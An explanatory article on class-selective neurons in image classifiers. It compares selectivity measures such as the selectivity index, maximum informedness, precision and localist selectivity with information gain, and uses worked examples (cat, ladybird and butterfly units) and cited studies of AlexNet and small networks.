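# Class selectivity of neurons and how much information it carries about class labels

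## Units, class labels and the question of how much one tells about the other

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the network's answers match the labels that people have attached to a large set of example pictures. The network computes thousands of intermediate values between the picture and the answer. Researchers call a value class-selective when it is high for pictures of only one or a few classes and low for nearly everything else, whereas other values are high for pictures of many classes. They have often treated class-selective values as the parts of a network most worth studying. It seems natural to assume that these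 values also carry the most information about the label, and information theory makes that assumption precise enough to test.

### Layers, units and activations

A network computes its intermediate values in layers, each from the one before. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object detectors emerge in deep scene CNNs*, studied a typical network of the period. Its first five layers are convolutional, with between 96 and 384 filters each. Every filter slides across the picture and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly each place matches the filter's pattern. The grid is 55 by 55 in the first layer and 13 by 13 in the fifth. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons follow, where each neuron produces a single number for the whole picture, and then an output layer with one entry per class. After training on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection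 sorted into 1,000 object classes, this network ranked the right class first 57.4% of the time.

A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the notation of Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, slightly simplified, neuron j gives for an input x the output

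$$t_j(x) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_p w_{p,j}\, t_p(x)\Big)$$

where the t_p are the outputs of the layer below, the w are weights, b is the constant and σ is the fixed function. The usual choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The number t_j(x) is the neuron's activation on x. A neuron fires on x when its activation is above a stated threshold, usually zero, and with ReLU this has a plain meaning, because a neuron that does not fire passes nothing on.

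*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for one neuron of a fully connected layer or one whole feature map, or channel, of a convolutional layer. It averages each feature map over its grid to get one activation per image. Later work on class selectivity has mostly kept to this usage. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), for example, uses "units" and "neurons" interchangeably for the channels of its image classifier. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) left the output layer out of its measurements because each entry there stands for a class and so has to be class-selective. The open question concerns the hidden layers, where nothing in the training objective requires any unit to be selective for a particular class.

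### What a cat neuron is

"Cat neuron" is the popular name for a unit that activates strongly on pictures of cats and weakly on other pictures. The famous example comes from Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. They used no labels, so the network was not a classifier. They then tested its neurons one at a time on 10,000 cat faces mixed with 18,409 other pictures, trying 20 evenly spaced thresholds for each neuron and keeping the best accuracy. The best neuron separated cats from the rest with about 75% accuracy. Answering "no cat" every time would score 64.8% on the same pictures.

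The cat neuron did detect cats, but it was wrong on a quarter of the test pictures. Its name means that the unit responds more strongly to cats than to other things, not that it fires on every cat and on nothing else.

A unit's class selectivity also depends on the list of labels. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has a single class "cat". ImageNet has several classes for domestic cats, including tabby, Persian and Siamese. The same unit, if it fired on all domestic cats, would respond to one class in CIFAR-10 and several in ImageNet.

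Neuroscientists were asking what single cells respond to before deep networks existed. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) recorded from individual cells in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised cats while spots of light were shone on their retinas, and mapped the patch of retina that influenced each cell's firing. *Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972) proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. If only a few neurons are active at a time, each presumably stands for something fairly specific.

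The extreme version of that idea is the "grandmother cell", a cell that responds to one familiar person. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces it to the neuroscientist Lettvin in the 1960s, when his colleague Konorski independently had a similar idea. Recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for clinical reasons later found cells that looked much like this. The best-known example, described in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014), is a cell that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, landmarks and animals. On average, cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to only 1–3% of the pictures a patient sees.

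Rey and colleagues nonetheless reject the idea of one cell per concept. They cite an estimate that up to a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons take part in representing each concept, and that each neuron takes part in representing 50 to 150 concepts. Both figures are upper bounds, since the experimenters could show only about 100 pictures and chose ones that mattered to the patient. Still, a cell that responded to only one person in 100 pictures may well respond to other concepts that weren't shown. Even within this small set, some cells fired to two related concepts, such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower.

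Le and colleagues named the grandmother cell as their inspiration, and researchers soon looked for similar units in trained classifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained the architecture described above on 2.4 million photographs of 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they showed paid workers the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly and asked them to name the common theme and mark the regions that did not fit. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. In the later layers, many of the themes were objects, although the training labels named only scenes. The same object can appear in several types of scene, so a unit may respond very selectively to one kind of object and still fire for several labels.

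This method examines only a unit's highest activations. It gives a good idea of what strong firing means, but doesn't show what to conclude about the label of the many images where the unit responds weakly or not at all.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. Let Y be the label of a picture drawn at random from some collection, and let p(c) be the share of pictures with label c. The entropy of the label is

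$$H(Y) = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. With C equally frequent classes the formula reduces to log2 C. Two classes give 1 bit, ten give 3.32 bits and a thousand give 9.97. If every picture has the same label the entropy is zero, because there is nothing left to find out.

Now let U be the response of a unit, in the simplest case just "fires" or "silent". Among the pictures on which the unit fires, the labels have some distribution of their own, and that distribution has an entropy. The pictures on which the unit is silent have another. Conditional entropy is the average of these, with each response weighted by how often it occurs:

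$$H(Y|U) = \sum_u p(u)\,H(Y|U{=}u)$$

It is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, for someone who knows the unit's response. Information gain is the difference,

$$I(U;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|U)$$

which is the average reduction in uncertainty. Much of the literature calls the same quantity mutual information. It is never negative. It is zero when the mix of labels is the same whatever the unit does, and it equals H(Y) when the response settles the label every time.

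To estimate the probabilities, Amjad and colleagues sort each neuron's activations into a small number of bins and count how often each bin occurs with each class, on labelled pictures kept out of training. The coarsest choice is two bins with the boundary at zero, which correspond to "fires" and "silent". Splitting a bin can never lower the gain, so the two-bin figure is a lower bound on the gain from the full activation.

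A unit's response can vary a great deal without carrying any information about the label. Amjad and colleagues point out that a neuron may track an input feature that changes constantly and has nothing to do with the class. For example, an on/off unit that fired on the brighter half of all pictures would be as variable as such a unit can be, but its information gain would be zero if every class had the same mix of bright and dark pictures.

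### Two claims inside one intuition

The intuition under test is that a unit active for few classes must carry more information about the label than a unit active for many. Meta AI (2020), in a plain-language account of the research, attributes the popularity of selectivity partly to how easily people understand it, since a selective neuron can be described as the "cat" part of the network. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) presents class selectivity as a property that can help establish a neuron's "discriminative power for one specific class". It associates high selectivity with a localist code, in which single neurons stand for single things, and low selectivity with a distributed one.

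CIFAR-10 makes a convenient test case, because its ten classes are equally frequent and H(Y) is therefore 3.32 bits. Imagine two idealised units. One fires on every picture of a cat and on nothing else. The other fires on every picture of a four-legged animal (cat, deer, dog, frog or horse) and never on the birds and vehicles that make up the other five classes. The information gain of the cat unit is 0.47 bits, and that of the four-legged unit is 1 bit. The less selective unit carries more than twice as much information about the label. (The general calculation, for a unit that fires for k of C classes, comes later.)

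The four-legged unit carries more information about the class than the cat unit does, even though the class is certain when the cat unit fires and five classes remain possible when the four-legged unit fires. The cat unit fires on only one picture in ten. On the other nine, its silence rules out one class and leaves nine. The four-legged unit halves the number of possible classes on every picture, whether it fires or not.

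The intuition therefore contains two separate claims:

- When a unit fires, a unit active for fewer classes leaves less uncertainty about the label.
- Averaged over all inputs, a unit active for fewer classes leaves less uncertainty about the label.

The first claim is true for the two idealised units. When the cat unit fires, it removes all 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the class, while the four-legged unit removes only 1 bit when it fires. The second claim is false, because the cat unit's information gain is 0.47 bits and the four-legged unit's is 1 bit. The first claim concerns what a unit's firing tells us about the class of a single picture. The second concerns how much a unit helps to tell the classes apart across a whole dataset, and information gain measures only this.

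The same gap appears with a real, imperfect detector. On the pictures that Le and colleagues used for cats, the uncertainty about whether a picture shows a cat is 0.94 bits, and an accuracy of 75% only loosely constrains the information gain. If all the errors were missed cats, so that the neuron fired only on cats, the gain would be about 0.17 bits. If all the errors were false alarms, so that the neuron fired on every cat and on many other things, the gain would be about 0.34 bits. At equal accuracy, the neuron that fired only on cats would be about half as informative on average.

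Researchers who use selectivity scores know that the scores do not measure information. Morcos and colleagues use a selectivity index from 0 to 1 for how far a unit's average response to the class it responds to most exceeds its average response to the others. They note that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score, so they repeated their experiments with mutual information. Amjad and colleagues point out that a neuron active for only one of many classes has limited information gain, because its response hardly varies, but may still matter to the classifier.

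A unit may carry information about class labels without mattering to the classifier, because the network's later layers may not use that information. The standard test of whether a unit matters is ablation, which means fixing the unit's output, usually at zero, and measuring how much the network's loss or accuracy changes.

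## How class selectivity is measured

A selectivity score summarizes a unit's responses to a large set of labelled images as one number. Researchers use several measures, and the same unit can score nearly perfectly on one and poorly on another.

A hypothetical unit illustrates the differences. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, as ImageNet classifiers do, with 1,000 photographs per class. One of its units outputs 1 on every photograph labelled "ladybird". On each photograph from another class, it outputs 1 with probability 0.002 and 0 otherwise.

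### Five measures and one unit

The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues compares average activations, as neuroscientists had long done with recordings from brain cells. Write μ_max for the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_−max for its mean activation over all the other classes. The index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

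With ReLU units, whose activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same mean for every class) to 1 (no activation outside one class). It depends only on the ratio of the two means. At 0.5, the favoured class's mean is three times that of the rest, and at 0.9 it is 19 times. The ladybird unit has means of 1 and 0.002, so its index is 0.998/1.002, or 0.996.

Maximum informedness treats the unit as a yes/no detector. Pick a class c and a threshold θ, and answer "c" whenever the activation a is above θ. The hit rate is the share of the class's images that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that get one. Informedness is the difference,

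$$J(c,\theta) = P(a > \theta \mid Y = c) - P(a > \theta \mid Y \neq c)$$

and the unit's score is the largest value over all classes and thresholds. A score of 1 means that some threshold separates one class from everything else. The ladybird unit has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.002, which gives 0.998.

Both scores are close to perfect, yet only about a third of the photographs on which the unit fires show ladybirds. The unit fires on all 1,000 ladybird photographs and on about 1,998 of the 999,000 others. The false-alarm rate is tiny, but it applies to a group 999 times as large as the class.

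Precision measures that share directly. It is the proportion of the images above some threshold that belong to the class. Zhou and colleagues used a version of it with their paid workers, and they called a unit an object detector if more than three quarters of its 60 strongest regions fitted the theme. The automated version takes the n images that activate the unit most and looks for the commonest label among them:

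$$\text{precision}_n = \max_c \frac{\text{number of top-}n \text{ images with label } c}{n}$$

All the photographs that make the ladybird unit fire tie for first place, so a random 60 of them would include about 20 ladybirds, for a precision of about 0.33.

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* also starts from the strongest images but counts how many classes they come from. It takes up to N of them and gives each class c a weight f_c, the class's share of the total activation over those images. M is the smallest number of classes whose weights add up to a preset fraction. The class selectivity index is then

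$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

The reported results use N = 100 and a fraction of 1, so M is the number of different classes among the top 100 images. The ladybird unit's top 100 would come from about 65 classes, for an index of about 0.35. The index scores a unit that responds to a small family of classes higher than precision does. If the top 100 images were spread evenly over ten breeds of dog, the index would be 0.91 and the precision 0.10. In VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, more than half of the fifth layer's units had an index above 0.6, which means fewer than about 40 classes in the top 100. The first two layers had almost no class-selective units.

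Researchers still rely on a unit's strongest inputs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses them to illustrate single neurons, and reports that the neurons that recur across independently trained models become more selective as the models grow.

The strictest standard is localist selectivity, which the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues apply in their search for artificial grandmother cells. A unit is localist for a class if its weakest response to that class is stronger than its strongest response to anything else:

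$$\min_{x \in c} a(x) > \max_{x \notin c} a(x)$$

The size of the gap can serve as a score, which is 0 if the activations overlap at all. A less strict measure, recall at perfect precision, is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image of another class. The ladybird unit is not localist, and its recall at perfect precision is 0 because images of other classes activate it as strongly as ladybird images do.

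Now change one detail and let the unit output 0.9 instead of 1 on its false alarms.

| Measure | What it compares | Ladybird unit | Same unit, false alarms at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | average activations | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Maximum informedness | hit rate and false-alarm rate | 0.998 | 1 |
| Precision | labels of the top 60 images | about 0.33 | 1 |
| Class selectivity index | number of classes in the top 100 images | about 0.35 | 1 |
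| Localist selectivity | overlap between the class and the rest | no | yes |

The unit fires on exactly the same photographs as before. Precision and the class selectivity index depend only on the top of the ranking, where a difference of a tenth determines the result. That difference barely changes the selectivity index.

### The butterfly unit in AlexNet

The measures disagree in the same ways on real units. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied them to AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier built like the network described earlier. Using the 721,536 training photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, they recorded the responses of 5,210 hidden units: 233 from the last convolutional layer, 2,738 from the first fully connected layer and 2,239 from the second.

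No unit was localist, but the second fully connected layer looked extremely selective by the selectivity index, with 1,487 of its 2,239 units above 0.9. Only 14 units in that layer had a precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest index in the network, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 on the 100 images that activated it most strongly. Across all units, the index and precision had a correlation of 0.38, and maximum informedness correlated with either of them at only about 0.15. Different measures would therefore mostly pick out different units as the most selective.

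One unit in the first fully connected layer shows how this happens. Its selectivity index is 0.92, and 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most are Monarch butterflies, so by the three-quarters rule it is a butterfly detector. But AlexNet correctly classified 1,241 Monarch photographs, and the other 1,182 activate the unit less than the top 60 do, including 72 that don't activate it at all. A lower threshold includes most of the Monarchs and gives the unit its maximum informedness of 0.82, but it also includes so many other photographs that, by Gale and colleagues' count, more than 99% of those above it aren't Monarchs.

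They confusingly call that last figure a false-alarm rate, though it is one minus the precision at that threshold. The false-alarm rate in the informedness formula is far lower. Their highest-scoring unit, also a Monarch unit, has an informedness of 0.91, so its false-alarm rate can't be more than 9%. Even so, the unit could pick out some 65,000 wrong photographs and at most 1,241 right ones, which would make about 98% of them wrong. The published "over 99%" therefore can't be quite right for this unit, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

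The unit with the highest recall at perfect precision responded to only 8% of the Monarch photographs more strongly than to any photograph of anything else.

Gale and colleagues also tried activation maximisation, which generates images to activate a unit as strongly as possible. They showed volunteers panels of these images and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, which were trained to represent particular classes. The same was true of fewer than 5% of the hidden units they tested.

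They also tested two newer architectures, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet or on photographs of scenes. They chose 49 units that other researchers had classified as bus detectors because the units' strongest activations overlapped image regions that people had marked as buses. They tested these units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which had one of three bus labels. The top-ranked VGG-16 unit fired on 99% of the buses, and its average activation was about ten times as high for buses as for the other photographs. But it also fired on 49% of the other photographs, and 47 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly weren't of buses. None of the 49 units had a precision above 0.6.

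The bus test is a little harsh for two reasons. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a street scene with a bus in it may count as a false alarm if it is labelled as something else. Some of these networks had also learned to name scenes, and a unit that responds to anything bus-like in a street could suit that task well. The second problem does not affect the AlexNet result, because Gale and colleagues tested AlexNet on the same classes it had learned.

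### Does a detector have to be exclusive?

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this depends partly on the definition of "detector". They suggest that a detector need not be close to perfect, but that at some threshold it should fire on more than half of the images in the class, and more than half of the images it fires on should belong to the class.

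The invented ladybird unit fails even this moderate test, since it has two false alarms for every hit. It would very likely still be useful to a classifier, because its firing raises the chance that a photograph shows a ladybird from 0.1% to 33%. The real butterfly units are much weaker, but the same reasoning applies to them. Monarchs make up 0.17% of the photographs in the AlexNet test. If 99% of the photographs above a unit's threshold show something else, Monarchs are still about six times as common there as in the whole collection. The next layer adds up the outputs of thousands of units, so it can use evidence that would be too weak on its own.

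Gale and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the butterfly unit as responding to features that occur more often in Monarchs than in other classes, and they note that removing a network's most selective units tends to hurt the matching classes more than the rest. Martin's doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), gives an example from that ablation work. Removing a unit that was selective for wheels, but not exclusive to any one class of wheeled vehicle, lowered a network's overall accuracy by only 0.2%, but accuracy fell by 41% on Model T Fords, 31% on bicycles and 16% on unicycles.

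Martin would rather drop the cut-off between detectors and other units. He points out that Bowers and colleagues counted a unit as localist if its gap exceeded 0.5 in one study, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third, and that Zhou and colleagues moved from a precision of 0.75 to an entirely different criterion. In his own measurements, none of these cut-offs divides the scores into two separate groups.

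The disagreement is therefore more about the meaning of "detector" than about the measurements. If a detector is a unit whose firing alone is enough to identify the class, AlexNet's hidden layers appear to have none. The results don't show that a unit needs to be a detector in this sense to be useful.

### Martin's small networks

Martin co-authored the AlexNet study, which grew partly out of his thesis work, so his thesis is not an independent check on it, but it examines the measures more closely. He trained 108 small fully connected networks on three datasets: measurements of iris flowers from three species, handwritten digits in ten classes and pictures of clothing in ten classes. Seventy-eight of the networks learned their task. After removing units that never fired, he had 9,547 units to score.

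He found that the choice of measure can change which networks appear more selective. The networks trained on digits had a higher average selectivity index than those trained on irises (0.81 against 0.76) but a much lower average maximum informedness (0.68 against 0.96). As the networks grew from 20 hidden units to 400, average informedness fell from 0.90 to 0.72. The average index rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.80, but the effect of size on it was not statistically significant.

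The measures can give different answers about which class a unit prefers and how selective it is. For one unit in a network trained on clothing images, the index, precision and informedness each gave a different preferred class. Another unit, in a network trained on digits, fired on only one image in the test set. It scored the maximum of 1 on both the index and precision, but 0.0009 on informedness.

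A third case shows that all of these measures can miss a unit that identifies a class by staying silent. One unit output 1 on the images of nine types of clothing and 0 on every image of the tenth, so it separated the tenth class from the others perfectly. Yet its selectivity index was 0.07 and its maximum informedness 0.13, because the measures are based on which class makes a unit fire. Martin also computed versions based on silence, and the unit scored 1 on those. Such clean cases were rare, and including silence raised average informedness by only 0.02.

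He recommends maximum informedness because it accounts for both missed images and false alarms and doesn't give a unit a high score just for rarely firing. However, every unit that separates a class perfectly scores 1, however narrow the gap between its activations for that class and for the others. Localist selectivity has the opposite fault, with 70% of his units scoring exactly 0. He suggests adding the two scores together.

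However, his networks had at most ten classes, too few to show the main weakness of informedness. At the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, 98% of the images that made the ladybird unit fire would be ladybirds in a ten-class problem, but only a third would be with 1,000 classes.

### What class averages leave out

The selectivity index is the easiest of these measures to compute. It is also differentiable, which Leavitt and Morcos give as one reason for choosing it. It reduces a unit's behaviour to two averages, so differences in behaviour that leave both averages unchanged don't affect the index.

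The index uses class averages, so it ignores the spread of responses within a class. A unit that outputs 100 on one ladybird photograph in a hundred, and 0 on the rest, has the same class average as a unit that outputs 1 on all of them. The index can also understate how well a unit separates a class from the others. Gale and colleagues constructed data for a unit that responds strongly to all ten classes but slightly more strongly to one, with no overlap between its responses to that class and to the others. The precision is 1, but the index is 0.06 because the average response to that class is close to the average response to the others.

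An obvious remedy is to divide the difference between the averages by the spread. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) does this with

$$\frac{\mu_{c} - \mu_{rest}}{\sigma_{c} + \sigma_{rest}}$$

where the σ are the standard deviations of the unit's responses inside and outside the class. Other scores use the whole distribution of responses, as in the KL selectivity of Amjad and colleagues, the largest divergence between a unit's responses to one class and its responses overall. Some recent work hedges by combining scores. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion-related neurons in a model that handles images and text, ranks neurons by four scores at once. One of them divides a difference in means by a pooled standard deviation, and another uses the full distribution.

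Rare firing causes more trouble in practice, because ReLU units are often silent. The AlexNet butterfly unit outputs exactly 0 on 596,734 of the 721,536 photographs, and a fifth of Martin's units were silent on more than 90% of their images. The class averages for such units depend on only a few images. If a unit fires equally strongly on just 50 photographs, each from a different one of 1,000 classes, it has no meaningful class preference. But its average for any one of those 50 classes is about 20 times its average for the other 999 classes, so the index is 0.91.

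A unit like that would have the same index for 50 classes, and something similar occurs in AlexNet. In the second fully connected layer, the mean index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". If a high index meant that a unit preferred a single class, the second-best class should usually score much lower.

Researchers sometimes deal with this by removing the least active neurons first. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), which studies a model trained on sound, excludes the 5% of neurons with the least activation before ranking the rest by the entropy of their firing rates across classes.

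A dead unit never fires on any image, so both its averages are 0 and its index becomes 0 divided by 0. Leavitt and Morcos avoid this by adding a constant, 0.0000001, which gives a dead unit an index of 0, the same as an active unit that responds equally to every class. Martin removes dead units beforehand. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different average indices for a layer with many dead units.

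The number of classes matters as well. Take a unit that fires with equal strength on every image of k classes, out of C equally frequent ones, and on nothing else. The average for any one of its k classes is 1, and the average over the remaining C − 1 classes is (k − 1)/(C − 1). Putting these into the formula gives

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{C - k}{C + k - 2}$$

A unit that responds equally to five classes and not at all to the others has a class selectivity index of 0.38 if there are 10 classes and 0.99 if there are 1,000. On ImageNet, a unit can therefore get an almost perfect score even if its five classes are all breeds of dog and it responds to them identically. It also means that an average index from a ten-class network can't be compared directly with one from a thousand-class network. Informedness has the same problem, since the same unit scores 0.56 with 10 classes and 0.996 with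 1,000.

Other scores can shift in the opposite direction. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for interpretable neurons in models of tabular data, scores a neuron by the share of its total association that is with one concept. The paper warns that a shorter list of concepts tends to produce higher scores.

When the number of classes is fixed, units with smaller k always score higher on the index. On CIFAR-10, the idealised cat unit from the previous section scores 1 and the four-legged unit scores 0.38, although the four-legged unit has the higher information gain.

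## How much one unit reveals about the label

The cat unit and the four-legged unit each fire on every image from k of C equally frequent classes and on no image from the others. C is 10 for both units, while k is 1 for the cat unit and 5 for the four-legged unit. A short formula gives the information gain of any unit of this kind.

### Units that fire for k of C classes

Before anyone looks at the unit, the uncertainty about the label is log2 C bits. If the unit fires, k equally likely classes remain, so the uncertainty falls to log2 k. The difference is the information when it fires, log2(C/k). If the unit is silent, C − k classes remain, and the silence is worth log2(C/(C − k)) bits. The unit fires on a share k/C of the images, so the average over all images is

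$$I(U;Y) = \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{C}{k} + \frac{C-k}{C}\log_2\frac{C}{C-k} = h\!\left(\frac{k}{C}\right)$$

where h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability q:

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The same result follows more quickly because information gain is symmetric. It also equals H(U) − H(U|Y), the uncertainty about the unit's response minus the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. For these units the class fully determines the response, so H(U|Y) is zero and the gain is the entropy of the unit's on/off response.

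With 1,000 classes the formulas give these values, in bits except for the index:

| k | Selectivity index | Information when it fires | Information when silent | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.469 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.469 |
| 999 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 9.97 | 0.011 |

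The gap between the cat unit and the four-legged unit is much larger with 1,000 classes. A unit that fires for one class provides 9.97 bits when it fires, but it fires on only one image in a thousand, so it provides an average of 0.011 bits per image, roughly a thousandth of the information in the label. A unit that fires for 500 classes still provides 1 bit on every image.

Doubling k makes the unit fire twice as often but reduces the information when it fires by exactly 1 bit. When log2(C/k) is large, the net effect is a higher gain. With C = 1000, going from one class to two lowers the information when the unit fires from 9.97 bits to 8.97 and raises the gain from 0.011 bits to 0.021. In general, adding one more class changes the gain by about (1/C) log2((C − k)/k), which is positive when the unit fires for fewer than half the classes, zero at k = C/2 and negative above that. When the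 unit fires for more than half the classes, its silence is rarer than its firing and therefore more informative. A unit that fires for 999 classes has the same gain as a unit that fires for one, although their selectivity indices are at opposite ends of the scale.

One bit is also the most that any on/off unit can provide, since a response with two possible values has at most 1 bit of entropy. Even the best such unit leaves 8.97 of the label's 9.97 bits unresolved.

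The peak at k = C/2 depends on the classes being equally frequent. When they aren't, the gain is h(q), where q is the share of images that belong to the unit's classes. The same detector can therefore have very different gains on different datasets. A perfect cat detector would gain 0.94 bits on the test set for the YouTube-trained cat neuron, where more than a third of the images showed cats. It would gain 0.47 bits on CIFAR-10 and 0.011 bits on a dataset of 1,000 equally frequent classes with a single class for cats.

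### Units that make mistakes

Real units miss some images of their classes and fire on some images of others. Let p_c be the share of class c's images on which the unit fires, and let p̄ be the average of these shares over the C equally frequent classes. The symmetric form of the gain then gives

$$I(U;Y) = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c h(p_c)$$

The first term measures how much the on/off response varies, and the second subtracts the variation unrelated to the class. The two terms cancel for the unit from the first section that fires on the brighter half of all pictures.

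Mistakes reduce the information gain by a larger proportion for more selective units. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and a unit fires on 90% of the images of its k classes and 10% of all other images. For k = 500, the gain falls by about half, from 1 bit to 0.53. For k = 1, it falls by nearly four fifths, from 0.0114 bits to 0.0025. In every 1,000 images, the one-class unit fires on average on about 100 images from other classes and 0.9 from its own.

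The ladybird unit from the previous section has far fewer false alarms, on 0.2% of the other photographs. Its gain is 0.0087 bits, not much below the 0.0114 of a unit with no false alarms. The information it gives when it fires drops much more, from 9.97 bits to 2.4, because two thirds of the photographs that make it fire come from the 999 other classes. Precision, about a third for this unit, directly affects the information when it fires, but it affects the average gain only in proportion to how often the unit fires.

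### Guessing the label from one unit

It would be natural to expect the unit with the higher gain to be the better basis for guessing the label. For these idealised units that isn't so. If the unit fires, the best guess is any one of its k classes, and the guess is right with probability 1/k. If it is silent, the guess is right with probability 1/(C − k). Overall,

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{k}{C}\cdot\frac{1}{k} + \frac{C-k}{C}\cdot\frac{1}{C-k} = \frac{2}{C}$$

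The accuracy of guessing the label from a unit's response doesn't depend on k, the number of classes the unit fires for. With 1,000 classes, a person who sees the response guesses right 0.2% of the time whether the unit fires for one class or for 500, compared with 0.1% without it. But the information gain is 88 times larger for the unit that fires for 500 classes.

A single guess is a poor test of how much a unit narrows down the label. If the guesser may name 100 classes instead of one, the list includes the right label 10.1% of the time with the one-class unit and 20% of the time with the 500-class unit. With a list of 500, the figures are 50.1% and 100%. The one-class unit occasionally identifies the label but otherwise rules out only one class, while the 500-class unit always rules out half the classes. When the guesser names only one class, these two advantages happen to cancel exactly.

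Information theory does provide a general link between uncertainty and guessing, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. Let P_e be the probability that a guess based on U is wrong. Fano's inequality is

$$H(Y|U) \le h(P_e) + P_e\log_2(C-1)$$

Someone who knows the guess still has to find out whether it was right, which takes at most h(P_e) bits on average. If it was wrong, they also have to find out which of the other C − 1 classes is correct, which takes at most log2(C − 1) bits. So a large conditional entropy means a large error, however the guess is made.

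Fano's inequality caps the accuracy at 16.5% for a gain of 1 bit out of 9.97, and at 0.7% for a gain of 0.0114 bits. The real accuracy is 0.2% in both cases, well below both caps. An on/off unit cannot come near them because its two values support only two different guesses, each covering one class in a thousand. A unit with more output values could. For example, a unit could take a different value for each class on a random tenth of the images and a single neutral value on the other 90%. Its gain would also be almost exactly 1 bit, but the guesser would be right 10.1% of the time. How close the accuracy gets to the cap depends on how the unit's responses distribute the information.

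### Three units that the selectivity index gets wrong

The k-of-C units are either on or off, and their responses don't vary within a class. The selectivity index and the information gain can diverge much more for units whose responses vary within a class or take more than two values.

**Equal means, different spreads.** Suppose classes A and B are equally frequent. A unit outputs 2 on every image of A. On images of B, it outputs 1 half the time and 3 the other half. Both class means are 2, so the selectivity index is 0. Yet the output always identifies the class, so the information gain is the full 1 bit. Maximum informedness is 0.5 because it allows only one threshold.

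A network could use this unit to tell A from B, because two ReLU units in the next layer, one computing max(0, t − 2) and the other max(0, 2 − t), add up to 1 for every image of B and to 0 for every image of A. A coarse measurement would miss this information. The unit's output is always above zero, so the usual two bins, "fires" and "silent", would give a gain of 0 bits. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) report in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, another version of the study described earlier, that finer bins hardly changed the ranking of units in their trained networks, so units like this one may be uncommon there.

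**A unit that almost never fires.** Take 1,000 classes and a unit that fires on 1% of the images of one class and on nothing else. The index is 1, because the mean over the other classes is zero. The information when it fires is 9.97 bits, as high as it can be. But in a collection of a million images the unit would fire on ten of them, and its gain is

$$h(0.00001) - 0.001\,h(0.01) \approx 0.0001 \text{ bits}$$

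That is about a hundredth of the gain from a unit that fires on the whole class, even though both units have the same selectivity index. The unit in Martin's thesis that fired on a single test image is a real example of this problem.

**A separate level for every class.** Now let a unit output exactly 1 on images of class 1, exactly 2 on images of class 2, and so on up to 1,000. Its highest class mean is C, and the mean over the others is C/2, so the index is

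$$\frac{C - C/2}{C + C/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

whatever the number of classes. The gain is 9.97 bits, because the output names the class. This is the extreme form of the unit that Morcos and colleagues had in mind when they warned that a unit with information about every class could get a low score. Adding 1,000 to all the outputs lowers the index from 0.33 to 0.14 and leaves the gain where it was, since the levels remain just as distinct.

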